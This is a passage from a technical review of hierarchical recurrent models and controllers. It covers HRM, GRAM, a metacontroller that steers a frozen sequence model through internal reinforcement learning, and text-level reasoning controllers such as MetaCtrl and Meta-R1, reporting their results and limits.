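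In Maze, the roles partly reverse. Swapping the slow state mid-run did almost nothing, while swapping the fast state destroyed about half of the valid paths. The fast state holds the route during most of the run, and the slow state becomes critical at the end, when the output layer reads it. Zeroing the fast state once did little harm, probably because the model can rebuild a missing route from the maze, whereas a wrong route leads it to errors.

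The mazes also left little for a planner to do over time. The share of valid paths rose from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%.

These results make "planner" a doubtful name for the slow module. A planner such as the one in Hi Robot decides what should happen next and leaves another module to do it. In Sudoku, the slow state looks more like a draft of the answer. The swap alone can't rule out a plan, because swapping a plan would also change the outcome, but the results can be explained without one. To show planning, researchers would need to find an instruction in the slow state, such as "work on the top-left box next", and show that changing it redirects the fast module.

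Wang and colleagues had offered a different kind of evidence, from the number of independent directions in which each state varies. They measured this with the participation ratio:

PR = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

Two directions with equal variance give a PR of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. Before training, the slow and fast states both had a PR close to 41. After training on Sudoku, the slow state's PR was 90 and the fast state's was 30. Wang and colleagues compared this to the mouse brain, where areas higher in the hierarchy also have more varied activity, but they called the evidence correlational. The draft-answer account could also explain the difference, because the slow state has to specify the digits of a whole grid.

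### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

Rodrigues and Kang looked for a plan by training linear probes to read properties of the puzzle from both states. By the last segment, the probes were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a digit broke the row, column or box rule, and 92% to 96% accurate at detecting whether a maze path was valid.

They then removed what each probe had found. A linear probe looks along one direction w in the space of activations, and the removal deletes the part of the state that lies along it:

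new state = state − (state · w) w

Removing the component along w = (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). These removals affected the answers no more than removing random directions did. A property can therefore be easy to decode from a network even if the decoded direction has no special role in the network's answer.

The deletion result is limited evidence about HRM for two reasons. First, some probes were less informative than their accuracy suggests. The probe for whether a cell was correct scored 82.5%, but about 80% of cells were correct, so always answering "correct" would have done almost as well. Deleting the direction of such a probe was unlikely to matter. Another probe was much more informative, identifying which of ten symbols a cell contained 98.9% of the time. Second, the network might store a property along several directions, in which case deleting one would leave the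 rest intact. The result shows that the model doesn't depend on the probe's particular direction, but the model may still use the property.

Rodrigues and Kang also used sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of them active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by about 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4, an insignificant difference. When they trained a new HRM without the one-step shortcut within each segment, removing either set lowered accuracy by about 29.6 points, so the model depended far more on its features, but no more on the most active ones than on random ones.

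This makes it less likely that researchers can direct HRM by editing a few features. Rodrigues and Kang think the hierarchy is valuable mainly because its two states give researchers two separate places to intervene. Swapping a whole state has a large effect, but it replaces the solution instead of making a chosen change to it.

### Randomness in the slow state

If HRM gets stuck at false solutions, a model that can take different routes should do better. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, built this into a successor called GRAM. Like HRM, it has a fast state that updates several times for each slow update. The slow module first computes a proposed state u, and the model then adds a random nudge:

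new slow state = u + ε, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(u) and standard deviation σ(u)

The network learns both the mean μ and the spread σ. If one number in u is 1.0, with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the new value will usually lie between 1.0 and 1.4. The mean directs the computation, and the spread determines how much the model explores. The fast updates contain no randomness.

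During training, a network that is given the correct answer produces a second set of nudges. The loss rewards correct answers reached with this second set and penalises any difference between the distributions of the two sets. The model thus learns to produce useful nudges without being given the answer. At test time, it can run many times in parallel and take a majority vote over the results.

GRAM outperformed HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model and looped transformers (which repeat the same layers on a single state) on Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI, even without voting. HRM always gives the same answer to the same input, but GRAM can find different solutions to a problem that has several, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

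In GRAM, the slow state is a convenient place to influence a long computation. But HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model also have two timescales, so GRAM's lead over them measures the value of randomness rather than the value of two timescales. Baek and colleagues note that their method also works with single-state networks.

### The makers' language model

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest HRM's makers have come to a reply. It compares a billion-parameter HRM language model with other designs at nearly equal training computation, a comparison missing from the early HRM results. Each module has 16 layers, and the model runs two cycles of three fast updates and one slow one. The researchers left out learned halting to keep the design simple.

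HRM-Text matched some models with two to seven times as many parameters after far less training, but much of that efficiency came from how it was trained. It learned only from pairs of instructions and responses, learned to predict only the responses, and could read each instruction in both directions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the last two changes raised an ordinary transformer's score from 40.6% to 53.2%. Switching to the HRM design raised it to 60.7%, so the architecture accounted for about 7.5 of the 20 points gained.

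The table gives scores on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic.

| Network | Parameters | How it processes the text | DROP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | Fast and slow modules in two cycles | 82.2 |
| RINS | 1 billion | First half seven times, then second half once | 79.9 |
| Deep transformer | 3 billion | One pass | 77.0 |
| Looped transformer | 1 billion | Whole network four times | 76.2 |
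| Transformer | 1 billion | One pass, with more training text | 75.3 |
| Wide transformer | 3 billion | One pass | 74.0 |

HRM-Text provides the best evidence that the two-module design can help. It beat the looped transformer by 6 points with the same parameter count, computation and training text. RINS is an even closer comparison because it also runs half of its network eight times in total. The main difference is that its second half sends nothing back to the first. HRM-Text beat RINS by 2.3 points, which is too large a lead to come from the choice of about 9,500 test questions, though it might reflect chance differences between training runs.

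Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the Tiny Recursive Model's design at 0.6 billion parameters. The two scored almost the same on school mathematics problems (78.4% and 78.5%), but HRM used half the computation. This may be because HRM uses only half its weights in each update, and have little to do with planning. The Tiny Recursive Model's design shares one set of weights and uses all of them every time. Separate modules therefore let a model hold more parameters for the same computation.

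HRM's own developers now attribute its effectiveness to recurrence, which increases useful internal computation. In their measurements, HRM-Text's activations kept changing more in later steps than the other networks' did. *Mimir* (2026) introduces another language model with the same architecture, which it classifies as a kind of looped transformer.

None of the comparisons in the table separates the effect of having two modules from the effect of running them at different speeds. A version that alternated between the fast and slow modules, updating each four times, would have the same parameters as HRM-Text and use almost the same computation. If it scored as well, the benefit would come from alternating between two sets of weights, and the slow timescale would be unnecessary.

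## A metacontroller that steers a frozen sequence model

HRM's makers trained its slow and fast modules together, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google trained the two levels separately in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025). They first trained a network to predict the behaviour of simulated agents, then froze it and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to steer it by changing its residual stream.

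The agents in the recordings pursued one goal after another. Without any labels, the metacontroller learned to keep one setting while an agent pursued a goal and change it when the goal changed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to choose the settings, and solved long tasks on which ordinary fine-tuning failed.

### Predicting agents whose goals are hidden

The lower module, or base model, is a sequence model. It works like a language model but predicts actions instead of words. Its training data were recordings of agents that visited coloured cells in a particular order. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards and no information about which order an agent was following. The training loss was

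loss = sum over steps of [ −ln p(action | observations so far) − λ ln p(next observation | observations so far) ]

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the action the agent took. The second term, weighted by λ, is small when the model gives a high probability to what the agent observed next.

Kobayashi and colleagues used two environments. In the grid world, an agent moves one cell at a time on a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours and four walls. In the ant task, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a 4 × 4 arena with four colours by controlling its eight joints. An attempt fails if the agent visits a colour out of order or reaches the time limit of 100 steps in the grid world or 500 in the ant task.

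| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | Four pairs of colours: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 | Four single colours: 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Training tasks | 16 sequences of three subgoals | 16 sequences of three subgoals |
| Test task | Six subgoals: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1, 2–3 | Four subgoals: 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Base model | Six-layer transformer | Eight-layer recurrent network |

There are 12 possible transitions from one subgoal to another. The training tasks include eight of them, and the test tasks use only the other four. The test therefore requires the agent to put familiar subgoals in an order it has never seen, which is a form of compositional generalisation, as well as to handle longer sequences.

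### Subgoals in the residual stream

A model that predicts an agent's moves well probably has some estimate of where the agent is going. Kobayashi and colleagues looked for one by training linear probes to identify the current subgoal from the grid-world model's residual stream. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four subgoals. Perfect accuracy is impossible because an agent's first moves towards one colour can look exactly like moves towards another. The probes gave more probability to the right subgoal as the agent moved along its route.

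Since a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, the researchers also intervened. Between two layers of the base model, they inserted a controller, a matrix U that changes the residual-stream vector e:

e ← e + Ue

The change depends on e, whereas the simplest kind of steering adds the same vector every time. For example, if U adds half of the second number in e to the first, (1, 2) becomes (2, 2), but (1, −2) becomes (0, −2). The same controller can therefore have different effects as the agent's situation changes.

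At this stage, the researchers used labels to train one controller for each subgoal. Each controller learned to make the frozen base model predict the moves of an agent pursuing that subgoal. The researchers then switched the controllers on in the order the test task required, and the frozen model completed the longer, newly ordered tasks with a high success rate.

Controllers worked best near the middle of the model, although probes could also read the subgoal in most of the later layers. The later layers seem to turn a subgoal into individual moves, so a controller near the end would act too late to affect much of that process.

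Controllers generalised better when the base model had trained for longer and had also learned to predict observations. Including some random moves in the training demonstrations did little harm.

### How the metacontroller works

The metacontroller replaces the labels and the manual switching. At each step t of a recording, it does the following:

1. An encoder reads the current activations, a summary of the earlier ones and a summary of the whole recording. It outputs the mean μ_t and the variance Σ_t of a normal distribution.
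2. The metacontroller draws a proposed code, z̃_t, from that distribution. A code is a list of eight numbers.
3. A switching unit reads the current activations, the summary of earlier ones and the previous code. It outputs β_t, a number between 0 and 1.
4. The metacontroller updates the code by the rule z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_(t−1).
5. A decoder turns the code into a matrix U_t, which changes the residual stream as before.

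The old code stays in place when β_t is close to 0, and the proposal replaces it when β_t is close to 1. As long as the code stays the same, the matrix does too, and the base model keeps pursuing one subgoal while adjusting each move to the agent's surroundings.

The encoder processes the whole recording because a goal often becomes clear only later. An agent heading for red may start out exactly like one heading for green, so the early steps alone often don't determine the right code. Given the later steps too, the encoder can propose the right code from the first step.

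This access also creates a way to cheat. The encoder could write every coming action into the codes, which would make the predictions almost perfect without any notion of a subgoal. The training loss discourages this by charging for information:

loss = sum over steps of [ −ln p(action | observations so far, codes so far) + α × KL(N(μ_t, Σ_t) ‖ N(0, I)) ]

The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from N(0, I), a standard normal distribution that is the same whatever the agent is doing. For a code with one number, mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

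½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is about 3.8 for a precise proposal with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, and zero for a proposal with μ = 0 and σ = 1, which conveys no information. This penalty is the information bottleneck, and α sets its weight.

The bottleneck also encourages infrequent switching. When β_t is close to 0, the proposal has almost no effect, so the encoder can avoid the bottleneck's penalty by proposing random noise. The benefit of a precise proposal outweighs the penalty only when the code is about to change. Although the loss doesn't penalise switching directly, after training β_t stayed near 0 or 1 and rose when the agent moved on to a new subgoal. In the examples the researchers plotted, the switches matched the true subgoals almost perfectly. Agents that learn options from reward alone tend to lose this kind of temporal abstraction.

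### A recording with two subgoals

In an invented example, a recording shows an ant walking to a blue cell and then a red one. Each code has two numbers instead of eight to keep the arithmetic short.

1. At step 1, the encoder proposes (1.2, −0.4). β is 1, so this becomes the code, and the decoder turns it into a matrix that makes the base model head for blue.
2. From step 2 to step 59, β is 0. The encoder's proposals are noise, and the code and matrix stay the same. The predicted joint movements still change at every step as the ant walks and turns.
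3. At step 60, the ant reaches blue. β rises to 0.98 and the encoder proposes (−0.9, 0.7). The new code is 0.98 × (−0.9, 0.7) + 0.02 × (1.2, −0.4), or about (−0.86, 0.68).
4. From step 61 to step 130, β is 0 again, and the new matrix makes the base model head for red.

The metacontroller pays for two informative proposals and in return predicts 130 actions more accurately.

### Internal reinforcement learning

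An agent acting in real time has no recording of its own future, so it can't use the encoder. Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a policy, a one-layer recurrent network that chooses codes based on the activations so far. They trained this policy by reward and kept everything else fixed, including the switching unit and the decoder. The switching unit had never used the future, so they kept it and only rounded its output to 0 or 1.

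They call the method internal RL because it treats the frozen model as part of the environment. The policy's observations are the model's activations, and its actions are codes. In the two-colour example, the policy would make two decisions instead of 130. It would choose a code at step 1, let the frozen model act until it reached blue, and then choose another.

The only reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence. Training compares each attempt with the others in its batch:

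advantage = (reward − batch average) / (batch standard deviation + small constant)

If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. If one attempt in a batch of 1,024 succeeds, its advantage is about 31 and each failure's is about −0.03, so the update strongly favours the choices made in the successful attempt.

The first success is therefore crucial. When the pretrained model samples ordinary actions from its own predictions, it completes a test task about once in a million attempts, because it mostly reproduces sequences like those it was trained on. A policy that picked each of six subgoals at random from four options would get the whole order right once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. That would mean a success about every four batches instead of every thousand, on the optimistic assumption that every code reliably leads to its subgoal.

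Longer-lasting choices also make it easier to learn from a success. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the probability of every action in the attempt, and the randomness of each action adds noise to the update. In internal RL, the policy outputs a preferred code μ and then adds random variation ε. The update for each decision is proportional to

reward × ε × gradient of μ

This shifts the preferred code towards variations that led to success. Kobayashi and colleagues show mathematically that the noise in this update does not grow with the number of steps a code lasts. It does grow with the number of values in a code, so the method works best with small codes that each last a long time.

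### Which parts were needed

The researchers ran each method 30 times, three times for each of ten pretrained base models. They tuned the learning rates of all the methods.

| Method | How long a code lasts | Base model while the codes are learned | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal RL | Until the switching unit changes it | Frozen | High success rate |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No codes | No such stage | Failed |
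| Switching at every step | One step | Frozen | Some early success, but no lasting improvement |
| Joint training | Usually the whole sequence | Trained with the metacontroller | Stayed near zero |
| CompILE | A number of steps inferred during training | Trained with the codes | Failed |

None of the comparison methods learned the tasks within a million attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning was almost certain to fail, because a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt gives an average of about one success in the entire run. Exploring one action at a time is therefore very inefficient here, but fine-tuning might still work with far more attempts or with rewards for partial progress.

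CompILE is an earlier method that also learns skills from unlabelled demonstrations. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) explains that CompILE draws a skill and its duration in steps at the same time. The metacontroller instead decides at every step whether to continue the skill, so it can continue until the ant reaches blue. Kobayashi and colleagues adapted CompILE to use the same kind of sequence model, but their version read raw observations instead of activations. In the grid world, they also trained it for half as many steps as the metacontroller. Because CompILE differed from the metacontroller in several ways, its failure doesn't show which differences mattered.

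Switching at every step is a more informative comparison because the researchers removed the switching rule before training the metacontroller, so the system could not come to depend on it. At the start of reinforcement learning, this version succeeded quite often, well above the rate for ordinary actions, but it could not learn from those successes. Long-lasting codes therefore helped the policy to learn from reward as well as to explore.

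Nachum and colleagues, by contrast, found that hierarchy helped their ant agents mainly through exploration. The timing of rewards may explain the difference. Their agents received rewards along the way, whereas here a single reward at the end must be shared among all the choices in an attempt, so making fewer choices helps more.

The experiments show that a code needs to last for more than one step. They did not include a metacontroller that changes its code at fixed intervals, and one with a well-chosen interval might also have learned the tasks.

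In the ant task, the training data could explain some of the metacontroller's advantage. The metacontroller learned from cleaner demonstrations than the base model did, because the researchers removed random variation from the demonstrators' movements. Metacontrollers found subgoals more easily in such data. Ordinary fine-tuning never used these demonstrations, and training the base model on them first would make the comparison fairer. In the grid world, both sets of demonstrations were equally clean, so data quality can't explain the result there.

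### Why freezing the base model matters

Joint training gives the system more freedom because the base model's weights can also change. The jointly trained system minimised the training loss, but in most cases it learned to switch only once, at the beginning of a sequence.

A rough calculation suggests why. There were 16 training tasks, so a single code for the whole task must convey ln 16, or about 2.8 nats of information. Three codes that each identify one of four subgoals convey 3 × ln 4, or about 4.2 nats, because the bottleneck's penalty on each code doesn't depend on which subgoal came before. The single code therefore incurs a smaller penalty, provided that the base model can learn to turn it into three subgoals. But a test task is not one of the 16, so it has no code. A frozen base model can't learn to turn one code into three subgoals, so the metacontroller has to use what the model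 already represents, which is the current subgoal.

Kobayashi and colleagues examined this with a rate–distortion analysis. The rate is the KL term, which measures how much information the codes carry, and the distortion is the error in predicting actions. Training minimises distortion + α × rate, so varying α shows how much each extra bit improves accuracy.

With a frozen base model, the researchers found a sudden improvement. When the codes carried just enough information for switches to match the subgoals, predictions became much better than they were with slightly less. Invented figures show why this matters for training:

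| Solution | Rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly too little information | 10 | 10 |
| Switches match the subgoals | 12 | 8 |
| More detailed codes | 22 | 7 |

The middle solution has the lowest total for any α between 0.1 and 1. If the first solution had a distortion of only 8.4, the middle one would be best only for α between 0.1 and 0.2. The sudden improvement therefore allows training to find the subgoals over a wide range of values of α. This improvement disappeared with joint training.

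The ant task gives cleaner evidence about freezing because both versions started from pretrained weights. In the grid world, the jointly trained networks started from random weights, so the comparison mixes the effects of freezing and pretraining. The analysis used only one base model, picked at random, with ten training runs at each value of α. The researchers judged by inspection whether the switches matched the subgoals.

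### Directing the ant with borrowed codes

The metacontroller's codes have no labels, so a person who wants the ant to walk to blue must first find a code that makes it do that. Kobayashi and colleagues let the ant move under random codes and noted which code was active each time it reached a colour. They then applied those codes in new layouts.

| Test | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
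| Go to a chosen colour from step 30, even if the ant is heading elsewhere | 23% | 36% |
| Go to colour 1 straight after colour 0, a transition absent from training | 10% | 24% |

The codes carried over to new layouts and moments, but the ant missed its target in most attempts. Some of the borrowed codes were probably poor, since an ant given a random code can reach blue by accident.

The frozen model completed whole sequences with high success rates when steered either by controllers trained with subgoal labels or by codes that a reward-trained policy chose. A person can therefore direct the model fairly well by supplying subgoal labels or a task reward, but codes collected from observed behaviour provide much weaker control.

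### Built-in subgoals and two earlier proposals

The models are small, with 256 numbers in each residual-stream vector, and each environment had only one test task. The tasks also suited the method, because Kobayashi and colleagues built them from subgoals and trained the base model on agents that pursued exactly those subgoals. This gave the metacontroller a clear structure to find. Success rates in the ant task are relative to those of the demonstrators, who completed the test task in only 70% of attempts, so a score of 100% would mean about 70% actual success. The researchers advise caution about the size of the advantage because the setting was so controlled.

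Kobayashi and colleagues compare their design with two earlier proposals. In 2015, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested alternating between two kinds of learning. One network would compress past experience by learning to predict it, and a controller would use that network's internal representations to gather new experience through reinforcement learning. Their design resembles one round of this cycle.

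In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed a "configurator", a module that adjusts a general world model and policy to suit the current task. The metacontroller has a similar role. But LeCun's design learns abstract representations without a model that predicts a sequence one element at a time, and he left open how a system would divide a task into subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues' results suggest that learning to predict actions can help a system do this, at least when the data contain clear subgoals.

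### A reimplementation and related tests on language models

There is little independent evidence so far. The page for *metacontroller pytorch*, an open-source version of the metacontroller on the Python package index PyPI, credits a contributor with reproducing the interpretable switching in another grid world, BabyAI. The page gives no figures and no result for internal RL.

Kobayashi and colleagues consider reasoning in language models a promising next use, but text may not divide into subgoals as neatly as a walk between coloured cells does. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, 2026) reports that how far ahead a language model plans depends on the task. A metacontroller might therefore find fewer long, distinct stretches in some kinds of text than in others.

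*Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) gives a reason to vary control over time. It argues that a fixed steering vector suits multi-step reasoning poorly because different steps, such as recalling a hypothesis and checking it, call for different changes to the activations.

A related design, which Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Routing*, tested on language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, changes its control every four tokens:

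1. A small routing layer reads the residual stream at the first token of the group and scores 32 codes.
2. During training, the program samples eight sequences of codes for each text and keeps the one that makes the text most probable.
3. Each code adds its own learned vector to the residual stream for four tokens.
4. Training updates the routing layer, the vectors and the language model together.

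The method raised accuracy on four question-answering datasets by an average of 6.6 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning with the same data and number of training updates. A version with only one code gained about 2.4 points, so choosing among several codes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement. The method used more computation per update because it had to evaluate eight sequences of codes.

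After training, Yu and colleagues also switched the codes off or replaced them with random ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Codes off | Random codes | Chosen codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0 | 49.1 | 50.5 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.4 | 57.7 | 58.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 60.1 | 64.2 | 72.3 |
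| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 80.6 |

With their codes turned off, the models did about as well as ordinary fine-tuned ones, so they had not learned to depend on the codes. This is probably because the training loss also rewarded good predictions without them. Most of the gain on these questions must therefore come from choosing suitable codes while the model runs, and only a little from side effects of the training.

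Joint training did not ruin these codes as it had ruined the metacontroller's codes. The fixed groups of four tokens prevent a single code from covering a whole text, and a term in the loss encourages varied codes. Yu and colleagues did not compare their main results with those of a version whose language model stayed frozen, so it is unclear whether freezing would have helped.

Individual codes are imprecise controls. In the smallest Qwen3 model, removing one code raised accuracy on biology questions by 3.6 points but lowered it on physics questions by 4.0. Codes were easier to interpret in a tiny transformer trained on six-digit arithmetic, where many were specific to one part of the procedure, such as carrying a digit. Swapping one code corrected 27% to 31% of the transformer's wrong answers on problems with a lot of carrying.

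Other researchers have tested whether language models explore better when reinforcement learning acts on internal codes instead of tokens. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) reports that this made responses more varied. Generating responses took 1.13 times as long as with token-level learning, but each policy update took 0.86 times as long. In *LaDi-RL* (2026), exploring in an internal space also produced more varied strategies on programming problems than exploring token by token.

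Greater variety should make a first success more likely, but it may not be enough on long tasks. It was not enough for the metacontroller that switched at every step.

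## Controllers that direct a language model's written reasoning

Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller steered a frozen network by changing its activations. A controller can also direct a frozen language model through text alone. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a second model can read that reasoning and insert instructions into it. The controller needs no access to activations, and a person can read everything that passes between the two models.

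Most of these controllers are meant to save computation. Every token takes time to produce, and reasoning models often keep checking an answer they have already found, or even abandon a correct one. But stopping too early also reduces accuracy, so a controller has to estimate when more reasoning is worth the extra computation.

### Choosing how many simulations to run

Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained a network to make this trade-off in a physics task. A spaceship had enough fuel to fire its thrusters once and had to reach a target 11 time steps later, while the gravity of up to five planets bent its path. One network proposed a thrust. A second, the manager, either carried it out or paid for a simulation of the result, after which the first network could propose a better thrust. The manager learned to minimise

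total loss = task loss + τ × number of simulations

where τ is the price of one simulation. An invented example with τ = 0.05 shows why a flexible number of simulations helps. The table gives the total loss for two scenes, with the task loss in brackets.

| Simulations | Easy scene | Hard scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.60 (0.60) | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.09 (0.04) | 0.40 (0.35) | 0.245 |
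| 2 | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.215 |
| 3 | 0.18 (0.03) | 0.27 (0.12) | 0.225 |

The best fixed number of simulations is two, with an average loss of 0.215. A manager that ran one simulation on the easy scene and three on the hard one would average 0.18.

Hamrick and colleagues compared their manager with agents that were each trained to run a fixed number of simulations, from zero to ten. The total loss included a penalty for each simulation but not for running the manager itself. Across the penalties they tested, the manager's total loss was typically 11% lower than that of the best fixed agent when the simulator was a learned network, and 15% lower when it was exact. The best fixed agent is a strong baseline because its number of simulations could differ for each penalty. The manager also ran more simulations on harder scenes.

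Giving the manager a choice between two simulators helped much less. The manager usually picked the more reliable one, but only 9% of these versions beat the best fixed agent. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this partly to a training bonus that rewarded varied choices, which encouraged the manager to keep simulating when it should have acted.

### MetaCtrl: four instructions for a frozen reasoner

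Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, applied a similar trade-off to written reasoning. Their controller is a language model with four billion parameters. It learned to direct a frozen reasoning model with seven billion, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The reasoner writes its first paragraph freely. After that, the controller can intervene whenever a paragraph ends with a full stop or a question mark, by choosing one of four actions:

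- Continue: add nothing.
- Fast think: ask for only the essential steps, without repetition.
- Skip think: ask for the shortest route to the answer.
- Stop think: tell the reasoner that its reasoning is sufficient and that it should conclude.

Each action except "continue" inserts a fixed sentence into the reasoner's text, so the controller can't supply a fact or correct a calculation. Any improvement must come from changing how the reasoner proceeds.

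One of the paper's examples concerns a party where six witches each shake hands with ten sorcerers, and nobody shakes hands within their own group. Without the controller, the reasoner soon multiplies 6 by 10. It then counts all 120 possible pairs among 16 people, subtracts the 60 that did not shake hands, tries smaller parties and repeats its checks, using 2,479 tokens in all. With the controller, it uses 409:

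1. The reasoner restates the question, and the controller chooses "continue".
2. The reasoner notes that handshakes happen only between the two groups. The controller chooses "skip think".
3. The reasoner writes one sentence describing the problem as counting handshakes between two groups. The controller chooses "stop think".
4. The reasoner multiplies 6 by 10 and answers 60.

The controller classified the reasoning as sufficient before the reasoner had calculated anything. That was safe here because only one multiplication was left, but the same choice could lead to a wrong answer on a harder problem.

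The controller learned when to intervene from 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. A wrong answer earned −1. A correct answer earned

reward = 1 + 0.5 × (longest correct length − this length) / (longest correct length − shortest correct length)

Suppose three attempts are correct and use 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and a fourth is wrong and uses 500. Their rewards are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and −1. Training compares each reward with the average, 0.69, so it encourages all three correct attempts, the shortest of them most, and strongly discourages the wrong one even though it is shorter.

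Before training, the controller chose "fast think" 87% of the time on the hardest problems in a standard test, and "continue" less than 1% of the time. After training, it chose "continue", which lets the reasoner proceed without intervention, 77% of the time.

### What MetaCtrl gained

The next table compares the reasoner with and without the controller. The first five tests cover mathematics, GPQA Diamond covers science, and LiveCodeBench covers programming. The token counts include the tokens the controller writes.

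| Test | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with controller (%) | Tokens alone | Tokens with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 2,857 | 1,644 |
| AMC | 73.5 | 74.7 | 7,279 | 3,036 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 10,570 | 5,899 |
| OmniMath | 45.0 | 48.7 | 5,736 | 3,197 |
| OlympiadBench | 48.6 | 52.3 | 8,347 | 2,965 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.8 | 42.4 | 5,349 | 2,234 |
| LiveCodeBench | 38.4 | 42.3 | 10,516 | 2,932 |

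The reductions in token use are large and consistent. The token counts exclude the computation needed to read the reasoner's text, but Wen and colleagues also timed two other reasoners, each sharing one graphics processor with the controller. Answers took 50% to 73% less time than when the reasoner ran alone on the same processor.

The accuracy gains are less certain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is just two more correct answers. When the researchers raised the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 1.5 or 2, accuracy on AIME fell to 41% or 44%, below the uncontrolled model's accuracy. The published setting was the only one of five that improved accuracy on all five tests in that comparison. If the researchers chose it because of those results, the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

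Wen and colleagues took baseline figures from earlier papers, but they reran ACTS, another controller, which reached 40.9% on GPQA with about as many tokens as the uncontrolled model. Some of the 9.6-point gain on GPQA may therefore come from different test conditions, or simply from interrupting the reasoner.

The strongest baseline with this reasoner was TH2T, which fine-tunes the reasoner itself to recognise difficulty and redundancy. Over four of the tests, TH2T averaged 54.5% accuracy and saved 33% of tokens, while MetaCtrl averaged 59.0% and saved 47%. With Qwen3-14B as the reasoner, the strongest baseline was ASAG, which uses the model's confidence and attention to determine when to stop reasoning. MetaCtrl and ASAG were about equally accurate (74.1% and 74.0%), but MetaCtrl saved twice as many tokens.

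Larger general models made worse controllers. GPT-5.6-Luna, given the same four actions, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 to 76.4%. The best of the larger models reached 84.6%, just below the reasoner's accuracy without a controller. Several of them cut difficult reasoning short. The language models that supervised a robot arm similarly overrode good movements, which suggests that capable models are not automatically good at judging when to intervene.

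Timing also mattered. When the controller intervened every 300 tokens instead of at the ends of paragraphs, reasoning was longer than without a controller on all five tests. But the experiments did not include a controller that chose actions at random, taking each one as often as the real controller did, so it is unclear how much the controller gains by reading the text.

### Meta-R1: keywords as warning signs

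Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, used a cheaper form of monitoring. Before the reasoner starts, a small language model lists what the problem gives, asks for and forbids. It also rates the difficulty, which determines a reasoning strategy and a limit on the number of steps. While the reasoner works, a program counts two groups of keywords. Words such as "let" and "assume" can prompt a check for factual errors, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" can prompt a check for loops or aimless changes of strategy:

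keyword frequency = keywords in the passage / tokens in the passage

If a 200-token passage contained eight words from the second group, the frequency would be 4%. If the frequency exceeded a set threshold, the small model would check the passage for problems. If it found one, it would write advice, and the system would insert that advice into the reasoner's output one token at a time, as if the reasoner had written it.

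Keywords are only a rough guide, because a sound proof may use "assume" often and a wrong multiplication may contain no keyword. The system therefore also runs a check whenever too many passages have gone by since the last one.

Removing one stage at a time separates the benefits fairly well. These are the results with a 14-billion-parameter reasoner.

| Version | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens |
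|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner alone | 94.2 | 2,129 | 93.5 | 3,844 |
| Meta-R1 | 95.9 | 691 | 94.5 | 2,903 |
| Without planning | 95.7 | 983 | 94.2 | 3,307 |
| Without monitoring and advice | 94.5 | 650 | 93.8 | 2,770 |
| Without the step limit | 95.8 | 971 | 94.4 | 3,096 |

Monitoring and advice account for most of the small gain in accuracy, and they slightly increase the number of tokens. The token savings come from the other stages, which set the strategy and the limit before reasoning begins. Dong and colleagues did not compare the keyword triggers with checks at regular intervals, so the advice may have helped whether or not the keywords identified the right moments.

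The paper's headline gain of "up to 27.3%" is relative, comparing Meta-R1's 70% on AIME 2024 with the 55% of one of the weaker baselines. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoner, the most accurate baseline was Soft Thinking, which needs no training and no second model. Soft Thinking averaged 89.2% over three tests and used about 3% more tokens than the larger version of Meta-R1, which averaged 89.5%.

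### Cognitive Demand Steering: instructions in free text

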